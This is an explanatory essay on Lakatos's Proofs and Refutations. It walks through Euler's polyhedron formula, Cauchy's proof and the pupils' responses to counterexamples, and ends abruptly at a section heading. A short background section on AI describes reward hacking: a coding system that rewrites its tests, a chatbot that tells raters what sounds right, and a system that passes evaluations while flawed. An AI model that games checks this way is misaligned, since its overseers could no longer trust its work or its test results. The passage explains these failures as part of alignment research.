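# Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations and how alignment researchers respond to counterexamples

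## What are a proof and a counterexample in Lakatos's account?

*Proofs and Refutations*, by Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), is a philosophical dialogue about how mathematicians find, prove and repair theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that he fled Hungary after the Soviet Union crushed the 1956 uprising, wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge and became Professor of Logic at the London School of Economics. Lakatos published the dialogue as four journal articles in 1963 and 1964. After his death, John Worrall and Elie Zahar edited a longer book version, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976).

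The dialogue follows a single claim about solid shapes called polyhedra through a long series of counterexamples, which are cases where the claim is false. Lakatos is interested in how people respond to them. Researchers who try to make AI systems safe often face a similar problem. One proposes a method and argues that it will work, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and the first has to respond. The response may improve the method or only shield it from criticism. Polyhedra are useful for learning the difference because anyone can check the examples by counting corners.

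### A classroom with footnotes

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, attacks formalism, his name for the view that mathematics consists of formal systems in which theorems follow from axioms by rules that a machine could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his label covers both David Hilbert's programme, which is what "formalism" usually means, and the rival schools that tried to found mathematics on logic or on mental construction. Lakatos complains that formalism leaves mathematics without a history, because Newton's calculus would count as mathematics only once later logicians had formalised it. He also objects that it leaves researchers with nothing between mechanical checking and lucky guessing. Lakatos thought that most of the interesting work happens between those two, where people improve their guesses by criticising them, and that philosophers could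 study how they do it.

Lakatos presents his evidence as a conversation between a Teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. The main text is what he calls "distilled" history, tidied so that each move follows sensibly from the one before. The real history is in the footnotes, and many of the pupils' lines are quotations. For example, Sigma is quoting Leonhard Euler when saying that a claim which holds in so many cases is as good as demonstrated.

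The classroom dialogue sometimes differs from the history given in the footnotes. Three pupils question the proof almost as soon as the Teacher has finished it, but according to a footnote, the same questions never occurred to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, whose proof it was, or to many other excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, treats such gaps as a teaching device, because Lakatos wanted to move from simple cases to complex ones and the actual history did not follow that order. That is a fair defence of the dialogue as a lesson in method, but it also means that the order of events in the classroom is not evidence of the historical order.

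### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat polygonal faces. (The rough definition will do for now; the pupils come to quarrel over it.) Write V for the number of its vertices, or corners, E for its edges and F for its faces. The class has noticed a pattern and guesses that it holds for every polyhedron:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. The claim that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron is a *conjecture*, a general claim that someone puts forward as true and that remains open to refutation.

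Euler announced the formula in a letter of November 1750. Brasselet and Nguyễn (2020), in *An Elementary Proof of Euler's Formula Using Cauchy's Method*, report that his proof two years later was faulty and that Adrien-Marie Legendre gave the first correct one in 1794. Cauchy presented his own in a talk in 1811 and published it in 1813. The online entry *Euler's Polyhedron Formula* gives a computer-checked proof for convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes, using a different method. Nobody doubts the formula for convex polyhedra today, but the class is discussing all polyhedra.

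The Teacher presents Cauchy's argument as a thought experiment. We imagine that the cube is hollow and that its surface is thin rubber. If we cut out one face, we can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The result looks like a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining their corners. Stretching changes the lengths of the edges, but the flat network has the same number of vertices and edges as the cube, and one fewer face. So if V − E + F is 1 for the network, it was 2 for the cube.

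The next step is to draw a diagonal across every face that is not yet a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the additions cancel. The flat cube has five four-sided faces and needs five diagonals, which leave ten triangles.

In the last step, we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, the vertex between them and one face. V − E + F stays the same in both cases. The last remaining triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, so V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

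| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Five diagonals drawn | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine triangles taken away | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This would be a very roundabout way of counting for a cube alone, but it is useful because no step seems to rely on anything specific to cubes.

### A proof that guarantees nothing

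The pupils question the steps of the proof. Alpha wonders whether every polyhedron can be stretched flat after losing a face, and Beta wonders whether a new diagonal always makes a new face. Gamma doubts that the two patterns of removal are the only ones, or that a single triangle must be left at the end. When asked whether he is sure, the Teacher replies, "Of course I am not sure." Alpha protests that the class now has at least three conjectures instead of one.

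Lakatos has the Teacher accept the complaint and make a definition out of it. A proof, in his sense, is a thought-experiment that suggests how to break a conjecture into smaller claims. These are the *lemmas*. Cauchy's proof has three of them:

- Any polyhedron, after losing a face, can stretch flat without tearing.
- Every diagonal drawn across a face adds exactly one edge and one face.
- Every removal of a triangle follows one of the two patterns, until one triangle remains.

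Currie adds the further guess that the lemmas together imply the conjecture. This guess can be false even when every lemma is true.

Such a proof is useful because it gives critics several claims to test, whereas with the bare formula they can only count corners on one solid after another. The question about solids becomes partly a question about rubber sheets, which people may know how to answer by other means. When something goes wrong, they can look for the fault in the list of lemmas.

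Lakatos's use of the word "proof" may still seem odd, since most people take a proof to settle a question, and mathematicians do have proofs that settle questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos's own editors insisted, against him, that a rigorous derivation is not fallible in any serious sense once the axioms and rules of inference are fixed. The entry grants the point but adds that such a derivation shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Lakatos's definition suits an earlier stage of inquiry, when nobody has agreed on axioms and the central terms are still vague. His Teacher similarly concedes that proving improves a conjecture mainly in young, growing theories and may not do so in mature ones.

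### Local counterexamples and the repair of the third step

When a proof is divided into lemmas, a counterexample can refute a lemma, the conjecture, or both. Lakatos calls a counterexample *local* if it refutes a lemma and *global* if it refutes the conjecture. Each of the three combinations requires a different repair.

Gamma's first counterexample is local but not global. He removes a triangle from the middle of the cube's flat network, like a piece from a jigsaw puzzle. Only the face is lost, because its edges and vertices also belong to neighbouring triangles. V − E + F therefore falls from 1 to 0, and the third lemma is false. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so Gamma has found a flaw in the argument but no evidence against its conclusion.

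This calls for a better lemma, one that the example does not refute and that can still replace the old lemma in the proof. The Teacher thinks he only needs to add the word "boundary", so that the *boundary* triangles are removed one by one. He calls this a "trifling observation", a phrase the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier used when he corrected a proof of Euler's in a similar way. Lakatos says in a footnote that Euler had noticed the problem himself and abandoned the proof because he missed the trifling observation.

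The new lemma is false too. Gamma removes triangles from the boundary of the cube's network in an order he chooses. The eighth triangle lies on the boundary, as the rule requires, but removing it takes away two edges and no vertex. This leaves two separate triangles with a total of 6 vertices, 6 edges and 2 faces, so V − E + F is now 2 when it should be 1.

The Teacher could now say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He refuses because he thinks it dishonest to change his position by saying "I meant". He next proposes removing the triangles in such a way that V − E + F does not change, and the pupil Kappa ironically agrees that this leaves V − E + F unchanged, which is a tautology. The Teacher then makes a substantive claim, that it is *possible to number* the triangles so that removing them in that order keeps V − E + F the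 same down to the last triangle.

Kappa is still dissatisfied, and he has a point. The first version of the proof included an instruction anyone could follow. The latest version states only that a suitable order exists, with no method for finding it. The lemma has also stopped looking obvious. The Teacher answers that obvious claims are usually the ones that are soon refuted, and that a complicated claim that has been through some criticism may have a better chance of holding up.

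Later work supports both of them. The Teacher's lemma is true of the networks that matter here, but Lakatos credits the first proof of it to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy's talk. Simple rules for choosing the order of removal can fail. Brasselet and Nguyễn examine the rule of always preferring a triangle with two edges on the boundary, and they draw a network that breaks apart even though every removal follows the rule. They instead lift the flat network into a kind of pyramid, slice it with parallel planes, cut the triangles up along the slices and work through it level by level. The Geometry Junkyard's *Euler's Formula, Proof 13*, a modern presentation of Cauchy's argument, includes in its description of the network the missing requirement that one must be able to get from any interior point to any other without touching the outer boundary.

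### Global counterexamples and hidden lemmas

Alpha then gives a counterexample that is both global and local. He imagines a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, so that the two surfaces never touch. Each surface contributes 2, so V − E + F = 4 and the conjecture is false. The first lemma is also false, because if a face is removed from either surface, the remainder cannot be stretched flat. Lhuilier found such a case in a friend's mineral collection, which had crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals. According to *Mathematical Monsters* (2019), it first appeared in print in 1813 as an objection to Cauchy's proof, and mathematicians then overlooked it until it was rediscovered in 1832.

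Alpha's hollow cube shows that the conjecture is wrong, and the proof helps identify the assumption that the hollow cube violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remedy for such cases is to make that assumption a condition of the theorem. The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue try several other responses first, including denying that a hollow cube is a polyhedron.

A counterexample that is global but not local is the most awkward kind, because the conclusion is false while every stated lemma appears to hold. Gamma's example is an ordinary cylinder. It has 3 faces (top, bottom and the curved jacket), 2 edges (the circles) and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. With the bottom removed, the rest can be stretched flat, as the first lemma requires. The second lemma concerns what happens when one draws a diagonal, and a shape without vertices has no diagonals, so the cylinder cannot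 violate it.

If the lemmas hold and the conjecture does not, the lemmas do not imply the conjecture. The proof must have relied on an unstated assumption, called a *hidden lemma*. Gamma names two in Cauchy's proof. The first is that removing a face always leaves a connected network, but removing the cylinder's jacket leaves two separate discs. The second is that diagonals can cut every face into triangles, but they cannot do this for any face of the cylinder. The task is to find the hidden lemma, state it and add it to the theorem.

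Once Gamma has stated the hidden lemmas, the cylinder refutes them, so it becomes a local counterexample as well as a global one. The cylinder is the same as before, but, as Gamma points out, its classification depends on how complete the list of lemmas is at the time. When a critic is told that an example "violates none of the assumptions", this covers only the assumptions people have written down so far.

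Alpha dismisses the cylinder as a joke and an unfair test of a theorem about polyhedra, and many readers will agree. Currie cites a case from calculus that nobody could dismiss this way. Cauchy had "proved" that whenever a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. Niels Henrik Abel knew of a series for which this is false, and Philipp Seidel later re-examined Cauchy's proof and found the unstated condition it depended on.

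### Some background on AI

To make a system such as a chatbot, developers build a program with billions of adjustable numbers and let an automatic procedure change those numbers repeatedly so that the program's outputs score better on some measure. This is called training. Developers do not write down rule by rule how the system should behave, so they learn what the finished system does largely by trying it out. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Misalignment is different from incompetence, because a misaligned system may be very good at what it does.

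Much of this training uses human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers train a second program to predict those judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can earn a high score in a way they did not intend. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a programming system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing its raters might come to produce answers that sound right to someone who has no time to check them.

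An *alignment proposal* is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, together with a claim about when the method works. For example, one could train a second AI system to point out mistakes in the first one's answers, and have human raters read the criticism before they judge. The proposal's author might claim that raters with this help will not reward bad answers, even to questions too hard for them to judge alone. Like Euler's conjecture, this claim is general, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. A counterexample would be a bad answer that raters reward because the critic can find its flaw but cannot explain it to them.

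Researchers test many such methods on existing systems. They also examine them on paper, because some are meant for systems more capable than any that exist yet. A method may work today only because human raters can still spot most errors, and a good result today would not reveal that dependence. Waiting to test the method on a more capable system is also risky. If that system had learned to satisfy its evaluators, it would pass the evaluation, and its developers might discover the fault only after deploying it, when the harm could be hard to undo. Thinking of the failure beforehand takes little effort by comparison, and some researchers split this work, with one building proposals while another tries to break them.

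## How do mathematicians respond when a counterexample appears?

Alpha's hollow cube, with its 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces (16 − 24 + 12 = 4), refutes both Euler's conjecture and the first lemma of Cauchy's proof. Lakatos has the pupils and their Teacher try five responses. For four of them, he cites mathematicians who had seriously responded the same way.

### Surrender

Gamma says the class should scrap the formula and try something radically new, because a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten. Lakatos calls this response *surrender*, and it is the only one for which he cites no historical mathematician.

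Gamma is right that one polyhedron with a count of 4 disproves the claim that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra, and the Teacher concedes this. But the Teacher objects to throwing away the proof as well, because people can learn from its lemmas even if the conjecture is false. He compares this to Columbus, who did not reach India but did discover something interesting. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, distinguishes the complaint of some pupils, that Gamma abandons the conjecture too soon, from the Teacher's complaint that he abandons the proof too soon. Surrender also leaves Gamma with no way to find out why the formula holds for cubes, prisms, pyramids and many other solids.

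### Monster-barring

Delta asks why the class should reject the theorem and not the counterexample. The class has a proof, so he thinks the hollow cube must be a fake. He calls it a monster and denies that it is a polyhedron. This is *monster-barring*, which means redefining terms so that the counterexample no longer falls under the conjecture, and Delta does it five times in a row.

Gamma assumes that a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, much as Legendre defined it in 1794. Delta says that a polyhedron is only the surface. By that definition, Alpha has shown the class two polyhedra, one inside the other, each with a count of 2. Delta adds that a pregnant woman does not refute the thesis that human beings have one head. Ernest de Jonquières defended the same position before the French Academy in 1890. He argued that a point must be able to travel continuously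 over the whole surface of a polyhedron, and no point can travel from the outer cube to the inner one.

This first redefinition has some merit, because Cauchy's proof uses only the polyhedron's surface. Lakatos remarks that topologists, who study the properties of shapes that survive stretching, are quite happy with it. But Alpha finds two new counterexamples. If two tetrahedra share an edge, the pair has 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces, and 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. If they share only a corner, the count is 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. Each pair forms a single connected surface. Delta responds by adding two conditions that August Möbius had published in 1865. Exactly two polygons must meet at every edge, but four meet at the first pair's shared edge. It must also be possible to get from any face to any other without passing through a vertex, which the second pair doesn't allow.

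Alpha, a student in Lakatos's dialogue, loses patience and sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This would end the dispute because no counterexample could exist, but it would also leave nothing to investigate. Some mathematicians had come close to suggesting the same thing seriously. In 1852, Ludwig Schläfli wrote that a certain star-shaped solid was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula, and in 1860 Richard Baltzer wanted a separate name for the "non-genuine" polyhedra that violate it.

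*An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) classifies this sarcastic definition as a *proof-generated concept*, meaning one defined by what a proof turned out to need. That seems mistaken, because the definition uses nothing from the proof. Alpha proposes it after hearing the proof, but someone who knew only the formula could have written it.

The Teacher asks for a counterexample that meets even the strictest definition, apart from Alpha's joke definition. Gamma offers the star-shaped solid that Schläfli had rejected, now called the small stellated dodecahedron. Johannes Kepler described it in 1619 and called it an urchin. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. It has 12 vertices and 30 edges, so V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 instead of 2. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that the formula fails for it.

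Delta replies that a star is not a polygon, because a polygon's edges may meet only at its vertices and a star's edges cross. Gamma thinks the crossings are an accident of drawing on a flat blackboard. If we made the star out of sticks and lifted them slightly, they would pass over one another without touching. Delta then asks what the area of a star would be, and Gamma offers to define it. Mathematicians had already done so by adding up the areas of the triangles that join the centre to each side, which counts the middle of the star more than once. Bağçe and Başkent note that area is irrelevant in topology, because a small cube and a large one differ in area but are topologically the same.

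Because the students still disagree about star polyhedra, the Teacher asks for a counterexample that doesn't involve them, and Alpha offers a picture frame. A square frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Delta responds with another definition from Jonquières, which requires that through any point in space at least one plane cuts a genuine polyhedron in a single polygon. If the point lies in the frame's opening, every plane through it cuts the frame in two separate polygons, so the frame is not a polyhedron under this definition. Lakatos wonders whether Jonquières noticed that the definition also excludes some dented solids with no opening.

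Gamma's cylinder, with its count of 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, satisfies every definition so far. Delta adds that an edge must have two vertices. He then complains that people once invented polyhedra for practical purposes and now invent them only to find fault with the reasoning of their fathers. Lakatos adapted this complaint from Henri Poincaré's 1908 remarks about strange functions in calculus, where mathematicians had been having the same quarrel for decades.

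Delta's refusal to count the exceptions as polyhedra is partly defensible. Another pupil, Eta, remembers reading in a journal that brilliant mathematicians had proved the theorem for all polyhedra, and that it nevertheless had exceptions. Johann Hessel actually wrote this passage. Taken literally, it is a contradiction, and someone who cannot find a flaw in the proof may well conclude that the exceptions are not real polyhedra. The Teacher sympathises more with this motive than with Delta's.

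Monster-barring still has two serious faults. Each of Delta's definitions is *ad hoc*. Its only merit is that it excludes a known counterexample, so there is no reason to expect it to exclude the next one. Werndl also points out in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2009) that a monster-barrer decides what to exclude without consulting any proof, so we don't know whether the conjecture is true of everything the new definition includes.

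Monster-barring also makes it hard to see that the theorem has changed. Delta still claims that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra, but "polyhedron" now means something much narrower. Möbius's two conditions later passed into textbooks, and Lakatos complains that the books do not mention the twin tetrahedra that motivated them.

### Exception-barring

*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexample and narrowing the conjecture to avoid it. Beta agrees with Delta that the formula holds only in a restricted domain, but regards hollow cubes and picture frames as legitimate polyhedra that are exceptions to it. According to Werndl, exception-barring differs from monster-barring because a monster-barrer denies that the counterexample is a real one.

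Beta is also stricter than a pupil called Sigma, who would leave the theorem as it stands and allow it to have exceptions. Beta wants the exceptions written into the theorem, so that what remains is true. Sigma's view was common. Ludwig Matthiessen recalled in 1863 that his college notebook described a small pyramid stuck on the face of another as a case where, "oddly enough", the count was 3, with no further discussion.

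Beta's first attempt is *piecemeal exclusion*, which removes the exceptions kind by kind. He says that V − E + F = 2 holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and tells the Teacher he is sure. When the Teacher mentions the twin tetrahedra, Beta apologises and adds that the polyhedra must not have "multiple structure" either.

The exchange closely follows what happened to Lhuilier. In 1812–13 he listed three kinds of exception: solids with cavities, solids with tunnels, and solids with a ring-shaped face. He and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, were confident that there were no others, but both had missed the twin tetrahedra, which Hessel found twenty years later. Beta's list includes the twins but omits ring-shaped faces, and Alpha eventually refutes it with a *crested cube*, a cube with a smaller cube sitting in the middle of its top face. The rest of the top face is a square ring.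 The solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although it has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure.

A longer list of exceptions would not solve the problem. The Teacher says he doesn't need a new exception to show this, because Beta cannot tell when the list is complete. Each item is there because somebody happened to find it. A list that has gone unchallenged for years may be complete, or people may have stopped looking.

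Beta accepts this and tries *strategic withdrawal*, a retreat to a domain that looks safe. He notices that the class was mostly thinking about convex solids when it made its guess, and that the trouble began with other solids. So he now claims only that all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula. Legendre had done this in 1794. He defined polyhedra generally, offered a proof for all of them, and added a note in small print saying that he would consider only convex ones. In calculus, Abel similarly restricted doubtful theorems so that they covered only functions that can be written as power series, a particularly well-behaved kind of infinite sum.

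The Teacher replies that Beta may have withdrawn both too little and too much. The safe domain could still contain an exception. (Gamma points out that his cylinder is convex, and Beta calls the cylinder a joke.) The formula is true of convex polyhedra as mathematicians ordinarily define them, but Beta did not know that when he chose convexity. He chose it because the known counterexamples were not convex, and the same reasoning could have led him to a false boundary.

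Beta's theorem covers only convex solids, so it leaves out many others that satisfy the formula. If one corner of an octahedron is pushed inwards to make a pit, the solid is no longer convex, but it still has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 triangular faces, and 6 − 12 + 8 is still 2. Legendre also left out cases that his own proof covered. Poinsot noticed in 1809 that the proof works unchanged for infinitely many solids that are not convex.

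Legendre could have found those cases by checking where his proof used convexity. Beta doesn't check this either. He says that the lemmas will all be obviously true for convex polyhedra, and the Teacher reminds him that they had looked obviously true for all polyhedra too. Later the Teacher approves of a more careful version, in which one proves the theorem for a safe domain and then checks whether the proof used the restriction. If it did not, one can replace the restriction with the weaker condition that the proof did use. This would remove the convexity condition, because no step of Cauchy's argument depends on it.

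### Monster-adjustment

A pupil called Rho thinks Delta and Beta have both conceded too much. Rho accepts that the urchin is a polyhedron, still holds that the formula is true of all polyhedra, and says Gamma has miscounted. This is *monster-adjustment*, which means reinterpreting the counterexample so that it agrees with the conjecture.

Gamma sees the solid as twelve stars that cut through one another, but Rho sees a spiky ball with small triangular faces. Rho's version is a dodecahedron, the regular solid with twelve pentagonal faces, with a five-sided pyramid stuck on each face. It has 60 triangular faces, 32 vertices (20 where the pyramids meet and 12 at their tips) and 90 edges (30 between neighbouring pyramids and 60 running up to the tips). Vertices minus edges plus faces is therefore 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

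Jonquières made this argument in 1890, but Poinsot is the most striking case. In 1809 he showed that the urchin violates the formula. In 1858 he wrote that the formula was true for any polyhedron, including star-polyhedra, and did not mention having said the opposite. Lakatos's explanation is that Poinsot had begun to see triangular faces where he used to see star-shaped ones. Poinsot says at the start of the 1858 paper that the whole theory of polyhedra can be reduced to the theory of those with triangular faces.

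Rho and Gamma both count correctly, but they describe the same object in different ways, and there is no obvious way to settle which description is, in Rho's word, "healthy". Alpha is willing to accept both. But the urchin is then still a counterexample under Gamma's description, and Rho's only reason for ignoring that description is that it produces a counterexample. Sigma, speaking for Kepler, also supports Gamma's star-shaped faces by observing that Rho's triangles always lie in fives in a single plane, around a hidden regular pentagon. Someone who counts 60 separate triangles misses that the urchin is a regular solid made of twelve identical faces.

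Counting the urchin's faces as triangles doesn't help Beta either. As *Euler's theorem under the microscope* notes, the formula then holds for the urchin, but the urchin is not convex, so it is another solid that satisfies the formula and that Beta's restriction to convex polyhedra excludes.

Rho treats the crested cube similarly. According to Rho, four edges join the corners of the small cube's base to the corners of the large cube's top face, but other people's eyes are too untrained to see them. These edges divide the ring into four ordinary faces, so 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. Matthiessen used hidden edges and faces of this kind to explain away every known counterexample, including those with tunnels and cavities. Hessel had drawn extra edges on such solids three decades earlier, but he did so to show which similar solids obey the formula, so that readers could understand why the originals do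 not.

### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher accepts the picture frame as a counterexample and goes back to the proof to find where it fails. The first step is to remove a face and stretch the rest flat, which is impossible with the frame. Alpha explains that this step works for exactly the solids that could be inflated into a ball, and the frame would inflate into a ring.

The frame refutes both the conjecture and the first lemma. The Teacher gives up the conjecture but keeps the lemma as a condition. He calls a polyhedron *simple* if it can be stretched flat after losing a face, and now claims that V − E + F = 2 for all simple polyhedra. This is *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the lemma that the counterexample refutes and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube, the twin tetrahedra and the urchin are not simple either, so the condition excludes them too, although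 the Teacher was thinking only about the frame.

Alpha says he understands the method and will prove it by refuting the result. He then brings in the crested cube, which is simple, since one could inflate it into a ball, but has a count of 3. The Teacher answers that Alpha has refuted the improved conjecture but not the method of improving it, and looks at the proof again.

This time the fault is in the second step, where we draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal should add one edge and one face. But if we draw a line across the square ring, from an outer corner to an inner one, the ring stays in one piece, like a washer with a single cut in it, so we have added an edge but no face. Every later diagonal adds both. The proof therefore also explains why the crested cube's count is too high by exactly 1, because only one diagonal fails to add a face.

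The counterexample refutes the proof's claim that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. The Teacher calls faces that satisfy this claim *simply connected* and arrives at a second improved theorem: V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. Beta expects the Teacher to require instead that all faces be triangles. The proof never claimed that they are, and requiring it would be a bad mistake because it would exclude the ordinary cube.

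The Teacher has converted Delta, who now wants to add the third lemma, about removing triangles in a suitable order, as a condition too. Alpha asks where that would end, since the proof also assumes that 1 + 1 = 2. The class agrees to leave out lemmas that are trivially true or that follow from conditions already in the theorem. At this point, the class thinks the third lemma follows from the first two conditions.

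Beta observes that lemma-incorporation is a kind of exception-barring. He is right that both end with a narrower claim, but the restriction comes from a different source in each. Convexity came from guessing what the counterexamples had in common, whereas "simple" and "simply connected" came from the steps of the proof, which makes them proof-generated concepts. A reader can see why the theorem needs them by finding the step that fails without them.

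Lakatos credits Seidel with first stating this procedure of searching the proof for a hidden assumption. Seidel used it in 1847 on Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions. Mathematicians took longer to apply it to Cauchy's proof about polyhedra. Counterexamples had been in print since 1813, but for decades people refused to count them as polyhedra, listed them as exceptions or ignored them, without rereading the proof. It was not until 1869 that J. C. Becker pointed out Cauchy's unstated assumption that every polyhedron is simple.

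### The method of proofs and refutations

Alpha is so pleased with the new theorem that he calls the method flawless. Gamma then announces that his cylinder refutes the theorem. As before, the cylinder is simple because it can be stretched flat once its bottom is removed, and its faces count as simply connected because it has no diagonals that could fail to divide a face in two.

Alpha says that the cylinder is not a serious polyhedron. Gamma replies that Alpha did not object to the urchin, and that he welcomed refutations while he was attacking the conjecture but abhors them now that he has a theorem to defend. Delta, himself a monster-barrer, tells Alpha that he has become one too. Embarrassed, Alpha then argues that the definition of a simply connected face had always included an unspoken requirement that the face have at least one diagonal. This hurried repair would also exclude the tetrahedron,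 because triangles have no diagonals, yet nobody doubts that the formula holds for the tetrahedron. Gamma words the hidden lemma better, saying that diagonals can divide any face *that is not already a triangle* into triangles.

Gamma also complains that it is dishonest for Alpha to say he had this assumption in mind before he saw the cylinder. Historians have rewritten history in the same way for Cauchy. Becker called Cauchy's assumption an error, but Ernst Steinitz later insisted that the failure of the general theorem could not possibly have escaped notice. Gamma proposes that the class add the missing lemmas openly and acknowledge that the cylinder led to their discovery.

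A pupil called Lambda turns this practice into three rules. Two other pupils, Omega and Zeta, later add one each, and together they make up what Lakatos calls the *method of proofs and refutations*:

1. If you have a conjecture, try to prove it and try to refute it. List the non-trivial lemmas of the proof, and look for counterexamples both to the conjecture and to the lemmas you suspect.
2. If you find a global counterexample, discard the conjecture. Find a suitable lemma that the counterexample refutes, adding it to the list if it was hidden, and make it a condition of an improved conjecture. Do not dismiss the counterexample as a monster.
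3. If you find a local counterexample, check whether it is also global. If it is, apply rule 2.
4. If a counterexample is local but not global, try to replace the refuted lemma with one that it does not refute.
5. Whatever kind of counterexample you have, look for a deeper theorem to which it is no longer a counterexample.

Rule 2 calls for a "suitable" lemma. Gamma thinks the word is redundant, because any lemma that the cylinder refutes will exclude the cylinder from the theorem. Lambda answers that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then qualify. The cylinder, which has 2 edges, refutes that lemma, but so does the cube, which has 12, so the theorem would exclude the cube as well. A suitable lemma must be one that the proof depends on, because a lemma invented just to exclude a counterexample is no better than one of Delta's definitions.

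Rule 4 is needed because the first three rules can only narrow the theorem. The original third lemma, about removing triangles in any order, fails for every polyhedron except the tetrahedron. If the class had made it a condition, the theorem would have covered only tetrahedra. Instead, the class replaced the lemma with a better one and lost no cases. Omega wants to go further and replace the whole proof when necessary. In Gergonne's proof, for example, one looks into the polyhedron through a transparent face, and the proof works only if all the other faces are visible from there. Replacing it with Cauchy's stretching proof would also cover badly dented solids that have no such viewpoint.

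Zeta's rule 5 is the most ambitious, because it requires an explanation of the solids that the theorem has so far excluded. Zeta glues two ordinary polyhedra together along one face of each. Their counts add up to 4, and the two glued faces disappear, which leaves 2. (The edges and vertices around the join merge too, but there are equally many of each, so they cancel.) If the two solids touch at both ends, like a pair of horseshoes, they have to be glued in two places, so four faces disappear and the count is 0. The result is a picture frame, with a hole through the middle. Each further piece attached in two places adds 2 and removes four faces, so the count falls to −2, then −4, and so on. Beta treated the frame as an exception, and the Teacher said it violated a condition of the theorem, but Zeta can explain why its count is 0 and predict the count for solids with more tunnels.

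The table compares the five responses, with the two forms of exception-barring on separate lines, and the full method.

| Response | What stays | What changes | What one learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Nothing | The conjecture and the proof both go | The conjecture is false |
| Monster-barring | The wording of the conjecture, and the proof | The meaning of "polyhedron", "polygon" or "edge" | The terms were vaguer than people had thought |
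| Exception-barring by piecemeal exclusion | The conjecture, for solids not on the list | The list of excluded kinds grows | Some kinds of solid violate the formula |
| Exception-barring by strategic withdrawal | The conjecture, for convex solids | All other solids drop out | The formula seems safe in one domain |
| Monster-adjustment | The conjecture, and the solid's status as a polyhedron | The way of counting vertices, edges and faces | One solid can have more than one count |
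| Lemma-incorporation | The proof and its lemmas | The refuted lemma becomes a condition of the theorem | Which step fails, and for which solids |
| Method of proofs and refutations | The problem | The conjecture, the list of lemmas and, if necessary, the proof | What the proof had assumed without stating it, and sometimes a wider theorem |

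## When does a response count as progress in mathematics?

Lambda rejects the lemma that all polyhedra have at least 17 edges, although it would remove the cylinder from Euler's theorem, so a good response must do more than remove the counterexample. Lakatos has his pupils praise and criticise responses throughout the dialogue, but he never lists his standards in one place. The following four tests are this reference's own summary of them:

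1. *Independent reason.* Is there a reason for the change besides escaping the counterexample?
2. *Located fault.* Does the change name the step of the proof that failed?
3. *Content kept.* How many good cases does it give up?
4. *New consequences.* Does the revised claim have new consequences that could turn out to be false?

### Where the tests come from

*Ad hoc* changes, such as Delta's definitions and Beta's growing list of exceptions, fail the first test. A change can pass even if a counterexample prompted it. A careful reader of Cauchy's proof could have found the hidden lemmas that the cylinder refutes without ever having heard of the cylinder, but would not have found the number 17 in the proof.

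The second test comes from Lambda, who requires that every counterexample to the theorem also refute one of the listed lemmas. Lakatos calls this the Principle of Retransmission of Falsity.

The third test comes from Omega, the pupil who collects alternative proofs. He worries that each condition the class adds makes the theorem more certain but reduces its *content*, meaning the range of cases it covers and what it asserts about them. Both parts matter, because Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron gives up no good cases but reduces the theorem to the claim that whatever satisfies the formula satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding conditions could end in this tautology.

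The fourth test draws on a seven-stage pattern of discovery from the book version of the dialogue, which Corfield (2009) quotes in full in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*. The repaired theorem appears at the fourth stage. After that, mathematicians look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems, recheck what they had deduced from the refuted conjecture, and study the counterexamples as examples of something new. A repair that leads to none of this may still be correct, but people have learned little from it beyond the case that prompted it.

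### Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions

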